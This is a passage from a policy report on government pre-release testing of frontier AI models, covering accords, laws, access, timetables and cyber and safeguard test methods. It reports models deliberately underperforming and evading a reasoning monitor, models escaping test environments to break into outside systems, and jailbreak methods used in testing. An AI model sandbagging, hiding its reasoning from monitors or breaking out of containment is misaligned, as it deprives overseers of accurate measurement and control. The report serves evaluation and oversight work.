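A pledge is even weaker than an agreement with a testing body. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for internal controls on frontier models, a company team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. None of these involves a government tester.

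Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company can gain status from either pledge on the day it signs, and neither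 pledge includes a penalty for breaking it.

### Rules that already bind developers

The European Union has the broadest binding rules among Western governments. Its AI Act of 2024 places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by red-teaming, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

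A developer does not need the AI Office's approval to launch, but the office can demand documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For that purpose it can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

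Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time of launch, and to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta is still bound by the Act, whereas a company that declines to sign an agreement with the US centre has no obligations to the centre.

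California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they can face a penalty of up to $1m for each violation. The law does not require a particular test or testing by a government laboratory, so a developer that sets itself low standards may find it fairly easy to comply.

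New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators passed their own frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026.

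These laws closely resemble one another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in American states and abroad that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom also signed two laws that provide for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

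China does require official clearance. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The accompanying technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also put questions directly to companies' models.

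Most of this testing checks what a model says, including whether it respects "core socialist values", rather than whether it can break into a network. The Chinese rules show that a government can make companies change their models before launch if it controls the launch. They also show that a mandatory test isn't necessarily a useful one, since a model could pass with a high score and still be very good at hacking.

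| Rule | What the developer must test | What it must disclose | Official test needed before release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks, including by red-teaming | Documents and incident reports to the AI Office | No, but the AI Office can evaluate a model | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, by its own published methods | Framework and risk summaries to the public, incidents to the state | No | In force since January 2026 |
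| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks, by its own published methods | Framework to the public, incidents to the state within 72 hours | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Chinese generative AI rules | Mainly forbidden content | Security assessment and algorithm filing to the authorities | Yes, for the public services they cover | In force since August 2023 |

### Bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal statute required an American developer to submit a frontier model to the government for testing. Legislators had proposed several ways to regulate frontier AI, most of which relied on disclosure and private audits.

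The broadest was the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The draft included rules on transparency, risk assessment and security testing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would also have overridden state AI laws for three years.

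On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill drawn from that draft, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

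Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee had also approved a bill in June to put CAISI, as the US centre was then called, into law and authorise its funding. This would make the centre harder to abolish, which would help because a testing body that can disappear after an election will struggle to recruit good people. But putting the centre into law does not, on its own, oblige developers to submit models for testing.

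In September, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on another bill, which Semafor described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic then put the senators' agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

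The developers' own proposals went further towards compulsory testing. In June, OpenAI published a plan that would require CAISI to evaluate certain models before release. The centre could not block a launch, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. Khan (2026) observed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. CAISI's budget of $10m a year might not pay for enough staff. The plan would bring every covered developer into the programme, but a bad finding might still have little effect on a developer.

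An adverse finding would have had far more serious consequences for a developer under Anthropic's June proposal. As Khan summarised it, the proposal compared AI testing to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration and would have let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would have given the government less power to do this. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite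 it.

Unlike an informal phone call from an official, a court hearing protects developers from arbitrary decisions. But "imminent" is hard to prove about an unreleased model, and a judge would have to weigh uncertain technical evidence in the last days before a launch. If developers expected the government to lose most such cases, its power to block a model would give them little reason to fix the model beforehand.

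A federal statute can also override state laws on the day it takes effect, while testers may need years to develop reliable methods and hire people to use them. Khan warns that this could leave a period without working state rules or a working federal programme. Legislators could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws until the federal tests are ready, and by starting with a duty simple enough to enforce at once, such as requiring developers to give testers every new frontier model a fixed number of days before anyone outside the company can use it. The testers could then revise the tests as models changed, without going back to Congress each time.

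## Selecting the models and getting access in time

A duty to hand over every new frontier model works only if developers can tell which models it covers. Officials can define coverage using the amount of computing used in training, the model's measured ability, the developer's own judgement or a list of companies.

The EU's AI Act relies on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, so nobody has to test a model to learn whether it needs testing. But training compute is only loosely related to what a model can do. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can gain much of the larger model's skill with far less compute. A model may also achieve more if its user lets it work longer or with other agents, and training compute doesn't include the computing this takes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System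 Card* (2026) reports that the company's experts let the model direct up to 64 subordinate agents when they had it attack well-protected software. And as computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models.

Measured capability is closer to what a government cares about, but someone has to test a model's capabilities before the government can decide whether to select it for testing, and the result depends on how much effort the testers put in. OpenAI treats its own capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts or longer runs might reveal more capability. A model can also hide what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes.

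Chance can also affect which models are covered. Suppose officials decide to cover any model that completes a simulated attack in at least four of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 50% would miss that threshold about 17% of the time. Requiring 16 successes in forty attempts would reduce that to about 8%, but would take four times as much testing.

A developer can give the earliest warning about its model because it sees the model before any official does. On 7 August 2026, four weeks before it released Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the company's published definition, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026),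 the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra met this definition.

However, a developer has wide latitude in interpreting words such as "many" and "hardened". OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A developer that wanted to avoid a government test could have relied on Irregular's result and said nothing, and it would have more reason to do so the more a finding might harm it.

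The simplest rule is to test every model from a list of companies. Voluntary agreements amount to such a list, since the testers see the models of whoever has signed. A list misses a newcomer with a surprisingly strong model and includes every minor launch by a listed company. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Month-long tests of these models would have overlapped heavily.

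A government could combine these rules, using a list or a compute figure to decide who has to notify the testers of a new model, and then a short capability test to decide which models get the full month.

### The classified American threshold

The US order selects models by their measured hacking ability, and the NSA director makes the "determination". In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), that word could mean setting the threshold or judging a particular model against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that no outsider has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake.

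The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to be independent assessors. These centres already hold defence contracts, have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. Officials would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. It might be better for the centres to check the tests and the threshold between launches, so that their review does not use up days when the testers have a model.

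A developer does not know which tasks the NSA sets, what score makes a model "covered", or whether the threshold has changed since its last model. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, predicts that the process will work like a classified intelligence function. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, but the order sets no deadline for an answer and does not specify whether the wait counts towards the 30 days of access. A developer that asks late may have to choose between keeping its launch date and completing the test.

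Keeping the threshold secret has a clear benefit, since a developer can't train its model to score just below it. But the threshold gives developers little reason to improve their safeguards, because it depends only on what the model can do. To stay below it, a developer would have to make its model worse at hacking or make it appear worse.

### Leaving out open-weight models

In early August 2026 administration officials told developers that the tests would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Reuters learned this from two people familiar with the discussions, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. The White House had kept the framework secret, so outsiders can only guess why these models were left out.

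There are some reasonable arguments for leaving open-weight models out of pre-release testing. The government can download an open-weight model on the day of its release without anyone's permission, and the US centre has already assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after release. A Chinese developer is unlikely to give the NSA its next model, so a voluntary test would burden mainly American companies that publish weights. And if open models trail the best closed ones by some months, defenders will already have been able to use a closed model of similar ability to find and fix flaws.

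Testing after release is least useful for open-weight models. OpenAI runs most of Astra's safeguards on its own servers, where monitors block dangerous answers and staff can suspend accounts. If a tester finds a flaw in these safeguards a week after launch, OpenAI can fix it for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded. Those copies keep the refusals trained into the model, but anyone with modest skill and equipment can train them out. The head start for defenders also helps only those who use it, and a small hospital may not have installed the security fixes.

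OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. PYMNTS argues that this makes the case for the exclusion look weaker, but that does not really follow, because both companies' models were closed. The incidents are evidence for testing closed models and for containing them properly.

Kumesh Aroomoogan, whose company ZeroDrift sells compliance tools, told PYMNTS that once one bank asks whether a model went through federal testing, every supplier questionnaire will include the question. If so, developers of closed models would gain status by joining, and the exclusion would also keep open-weight developers from earning that status, however careful they were.

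For a model near the threshold, even a week of testing before the developer releases the weights would be worthwhile, since it would delay the release by only a week if testers found nothing.

### What each kind of access lets a tester find

The interface that paying customers use is enough to test whether safeguards withstand an outsider, but it is a poor way to measure what a model can do, because refusals can hide the model's ability. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, against an expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. The real figure is somewhere between 63% and 90%, so Astra may be better or worse than the experts.

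A thief who stole a tester's login to a version with reduced safeguards would have a capable hacking assistant until the developer noticed and closed the account. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack under its standard safeguards, and 92% under the looser settings that OpenAI offers to approved defenders. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled.

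Access can also fall between these two. OpenAI gave four private testing companies an interface that showed which layer of the safeguards had blocked each request, so the testers could concentrate on the weak points. None of them found a way around the safeguards that was severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

Records of a model's reasoning help testers interpret its results. If the model fails to break into a network, the records may show whether it lacked the skill, refused, or recognised the test and held back. UK AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, although more of its phrases were unclear than in earlier models. The summaries that ordinary users get were less dependable, and up to 80% were missing during long simulated attacks. Reasoning records are valuable to competitors, who could train a model on them. They can also mislead testers, because Astra is much better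 than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

Testers who have the weights could study the model's internal workings and retrain it to remove its refusals. They could also keep their tests secret by running them on their own computers, whereas a developer that hosts the model may be able to log every question. But anyone who stole the weights could keep using the model indefinitely. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra and restricts access to them within the company, so it is unlikely to want a copy on government computers.

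| Access | What a tester can find | What a theft exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Whether the safeguards hold against an outsider | Little that the public will not soon have |
| Reduced safeguards | What the model can do | A dangerous assistant, until the developer closes the account |
| Reasoning records | Why the model failed, refused or cheated | Training material for a competitor |
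| Weights | What retraining can bring out, and how the model works inside | The whole model, permanently |

For closed models, testers can probably get most of what they need from reduced safeguards and full reasoning records on the developer's own servers. Sharing weights makes more sense for the open-weight models that the American scheme leaves out, because a developer about to publish its weights takes a much smaller risk by giving them to a government three weeks early.

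### Fitting the tests into 30 days

The US order sets no timetable within its 30 days, but a hypothetical one shows how quickly they pass. Testers get access on day 1, and the developer releases the model to trusted partners after day 30.

| Days | Testers | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Check that the model and its reasoning records work | Supplies accounts and computing capacity |
| 3–6 | Run automated questions and short hacking tasks | Repairs faults in the access |
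| 5–16 | Run long attacks on simulated networks | Keeps capacity available |
| 10–18 | Attack the safeguards planned for release | Closes holes as testers report them |
| 17–20 | Read records and repeat surprising results | Answers questions |
| 21 | Deliver the findings | Receives them |
| 22–27 | Prepare the second round | Changes the safeguards or postpones the launch |
| 28–30 | Retest the changed version | Decides whether to release |

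This plan gives the testers 20 days, or about 15 working days, before they report. That leaves plenty of time for automated questions, and enough for long attacks if the developer supplies the computing power they need. Astra took 29 hours to break into a test version of a browser and another 12 to adapt the attack to the public version. Ten such attempts would take about 17 days if run one after another, but less than two if run at the same time. Reading what the model did is slower and needs people who understand it.

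A narrow test can be very quick. UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026), though the institute may have started testing earlier. But for OpenAI's Astra, the institute reported that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis of whether people could monitor the model, and it did not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. Studies that measure how much a model helps novices in a real laboratory would not fit into a short testing period either, because testers have to recruit people and wait for experiments. OpenAI released Astra while noting that further laboratory studies might change its biological rating.

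The timetable also limits what a developer can fix. Six days may be enough to add a filter or block a known trick, but it is hardly enough to retrain a large model and check the result. A test this late mostly gives developers reason to improve the safeguards around the model. A government that wants changes to the model itself has to start earlier, and it may not get enough notice to do so. If officials had waited for OpenAI's announcement of 7 August, they would have had 27 days with Astra before its public release.

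### Models that change and models already in use

Developers keep training and adjusting a model while testers examine it, so the public may get a different version from the one they tested. For example, UK AISI found that the first version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version completed it in six of ten. With so few attempts, luck could explain that difference. But the later version also broke into a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

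The product around a model can also change. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI updated its safety document to describe "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A tester who had examined Astra only as a chatbot would know little about how it behaves as an agent working unattended all day.

Testers could reserve a short set of tasks to run on the final version in the last days before release. If the scores differ much from the earlier ones, the developer would have to explain why or allow more time for testing. An agreement could also require the developer to report any training after the test and any new product that gives the model more freedom to act.

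Internal use is harder to deal with, because a model can cause harm without a public launch, and a test tied to release can then come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found three cases since April in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. In those cases a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

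OpenAI says it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It later stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Staff must now run alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions, before the company uses an Astra-class model internally. Wider use follows only after a restricted period. OpenAI took these serious measures because of its own incident and framework, before any government finding on Astra that it has made public.

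A government could ask to test any model above a certain capability before the developer lets it work as an agent inside the company. The American scheme sets no date for testing a model that the developer does not release.

### How Britain lost early access

In April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it feared that attackers would use it against networks around the world. In June, the US government cut off foreign users from two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by imposing temporary export restrictions. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July.

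On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. In its announcement, it said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

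The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's Astra before its public release that same week. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

People outside government disagreed about what had gone wrong. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such cases, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system and wanted governments to require independent testing.

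Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and described this as the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". Kelly understood the request to cover the models launched on 22 September as well, but neither company confirmed this.

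The White House had asked for American testers to go first. If they use all 30 days and the developer keeps its launch date, British testers start on the day the first partners get the model, so the request can have the same effect as a ban on British testing before release. UK AISI's test of Astra shows that the policy did not always have this effect, or that OpenAI did not always follow it. Anthropic launched without the British test and suffered no visible harm beyond some bad publicity. Its relations with Washington evidently mattered more to it than any status the test might have brought.

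The American government soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give UK AISI early access, though the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release and that he was "very confident" of access to the latest ones. But he also told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

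UK AISI has tested at least one newer model since then. On 1 December it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards disabled. Its summary gives no test dates, so the tests may have taken place after the release. A British law of the kind Newton-Rex wants could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would strengthen the institute's position with developers, but it could not help much if the US government again stopped a model from leaving the country.

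## Deciding what to test and running the tests

A frontier model can do thousands of things, and a small government team can properly examine only a few of them before launch, so testers have to choose what to look for. British and American testers have made similar choices about hacking and weapons, but different ones about testing whether a model might act against the people using it.

### What testers look for

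Both governments test models' skill at cyberattacks. This is probably the easiest of the serious dangers to measure, because testers can check whether a model got into the target computer.

How much a model helps with making biological or chemical weapons is harder to measure, because testers can't ask volunteers to make one. They measure harmless skills that a weapon-maker would also need. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology. The best models scored up to 60% higher than that, which would be a score of roughly 61%.

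Answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory, so the institute also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. An automated grader marks each protocol out of ten, and a mark below five means that something essential is missing. Staff then tried some of the protocols in a real laboratory to check the marks. In a related study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol compared with people who had only the internet. The success rates differed by a smaller factor, because odds compare successes with failures rather than with all attempts. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the other group would have.

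Testers examine safeguards separately, by posing as attackers and trying to get the model to help with something its developer has forbidden.

UK AISI also looks for signs that a model could escape human control or would act against its instructions. For example, the institute has 11 simplified tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power from a cloud company. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These tasks measure only whether a model can do such things when told to, and the institute has built other tests for whether it would do them without being told.

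### What the American programme leaves out

Under its published remit, CAISI is to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in the AI systems of America's adversaries. The remit does not mention American models that act against their instructions, nor does it cover persuasion or emotional dependence, which UK AISI studies. The risks it lists are only examples, however, so others could be added. The classified scheme under the June 2026 order is narrower and covers only hacking.

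There is a decent argument for testing for only a few things. The American centre has a small budget, and it can demonstrate a hacking skill far more convincingly than a tendency to misbehave. A developer would have many grounds to dispute a finding that its model tends to misbehave.

But the choice of tests also affects which flaws developers work on. In the formula from the worked example, a fix is worth making when (p₀ − p₁) × L exceeds its cost. If nobody tests for a flaw, fixing it doesn't change the chance of a finding, so p₀ − p₁ is zero and the programme gives the developer no reason to fix it, however heavy the penalty. A developer with one team of safety engineers might even move them from a danger that isn't tested to one that is.

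Safeguards seem to be strongest where developers have worked on them. UK AISI found protections against biological misuse much harder to get round than those in other areas, and attributed the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources behind them. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. This doesn't prove that government tests led developers to put more effort into biological safeguards, since developers had their own reasons to worry about biological misuse and there are relatively few innocent reasons to ask for help with pathogens.

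Testers could encourage fixes in more areas by choosing some of what they test at random after the developer hands over the model. If they had time for three areas out of six and drew all three at random, each fix would reduce the chance of a finding by half as much as it would if its area were certain to be tested, but the developer would have some reason to make fixes in all six. In the strict programme of the worked example, the fix saved the developer an expected $120m. Half of that, $60m, would still be well above the fix's $20m cost.

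### A cyber test, step by step

A cyber test starts with choosing the tasks. The simplest is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which testers hide a short string of text in a computer system and the model has to break in to read it. The challenges in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* have four levels of difficulty, from one for technical people without security training up to one for experts. Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, but a real attacker has to combine many, so the institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

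The testers then give the model tools. A language model only produces text, so they connect it to a scaffold, a program that runs the commands the model writes and sends back the output so the model can choose its next one. For most of these tests, the American centre, CAISI, uses a standard scaffold from Inspect, the open-source testing software that UK AISI released in 2024. Testers also have to check that their copy of the model works properly. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the Chinese model on its own servers and first reproduced the developer's published scores on two standard tests.

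Getting a model's best performance takes work, which testers call elicitation. They adjust the instructions and the scaffold, and they decide how long the model may work, usually by setting a limit in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model and raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The institute's best scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an ordinary one to reach the same level of success. The prompt can matter too. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems without the prompt that Z.ai recommends, the scores were 5–10% lower.

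Testers run each task several times because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. For Mythos Preview, UK AISI ran each capture-the-flag challenge five times and the network attack ten times, allowing up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the network attack.

Scoring is mostly automatic, since a computer can check whether the model found the right string. Longer tasks give partial credit, because otherwise a model that stopped one step short of taking over a network would get the same score as one that never started. ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, has 16 markers of progress, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. After scoring, someone has to read at least some of the records to check that the model solved the task in the intended way.

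Finally, testers compare the score with those of other models and of people, because a score of 60% means very little without knowing how hard the tasks were. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed human experts on over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The institute uses these times to describe a model by the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

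To combine results from several sets of tasks, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. On the centre's published scale, 400 points is a tenfold increase in the odds of success, so a model 400 points above the task's difficulty would succeed about 91% of the time. The method lets testers compare models that did not all take the same tests. But it describes each model with a single number, which will mislead if a model is unusually good at one kind of attack and poor at the rest.

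### A safeguard test, step by step

Testers turn the protections back on for a safeguard test. CAISI ran its capability tests of American models with the developers' outer filters disabled, then ran its safeguard tests on versions configured as they are for the public. GLM-5.2 had no outer filters, because anyone who downloads it can run it without them.

The centre wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The purpose has to be plain because security engineers have good reasons to ask many of the same questions, and a model that refused all of them would be useless to defenders. The testers first put the requests to the model directly, then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get round a refusal) and kept whichever worked best on that model.

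An AI grader judged whether each answer fully complied. Testers also counted how many of the expected details each answer contained, since a jailbroken model may comply but produce nonsense. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2's safeguards look fairly good on the 30 requests. But when the centre gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building a working attack but don't mention malice, it never refused in up to 300 rounds of work. The ExploitBench result gives a government better evidence of the danger, because a real attacker is unlikely to announce a criminal purpose. A developer that expected to be tested only on the 30 requests could do well by training its model to refuse questions that sound malicious.

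The centre also asked the models sensitive biology questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. The graders checked whether GLM-5.2 complied but not whether its answers were correct, so this test cannot show how much help a poisoner would have received.

Tests that use published jailbreaks show only how well safeguards resist the least inventive attackers. UK AISI therefore has its own experts look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many forbidden requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards. By late 2025, the institute had found one in every system it had tested. A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish safer systems from less safe ones if they all eventually fail, so the testers measure how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. This took ten minutes for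 one model, because a known technique still worked, and more than seven hours for another released six months later, which required a new technique.

The time experts need for a successful attack is a useful measure for incentives because it rewards developers for partial improvement. But it is noisy, since one expert may try the right idea within hours while another misses it for a week. Experts who have already beaten an earlier version will also be faster the next time.

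### What governments found in 2026

In two early pre-release tests, American and British testers jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. UK AISI published the results on 19 November and 18 December 2024. At about that time, the best models were only just moving beyond beginner-level hacking tasks.

By April 2026, UK AISI had found that Mythos Preview could solve 73% of its expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. The institute described this work as pre-deployment testing. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole attack on the simulated company network. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete the attack on a second simulated network, which included industrial controls. Because it got stuck on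 the ordinary office computers, the testers learned little about its skill with industrial equipment.

The institute's simulated network had no defenders, no software watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. They did conclude that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks once somebody had got it inside. That is already a serious risk for a small hospital that has not updated its computers.

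CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's release. It compared the model with three American ones.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on Chrome's engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
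| Fixing faults in real software (public test) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Advanced science questions (public test) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's from December 2025. It was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was then only four months old.

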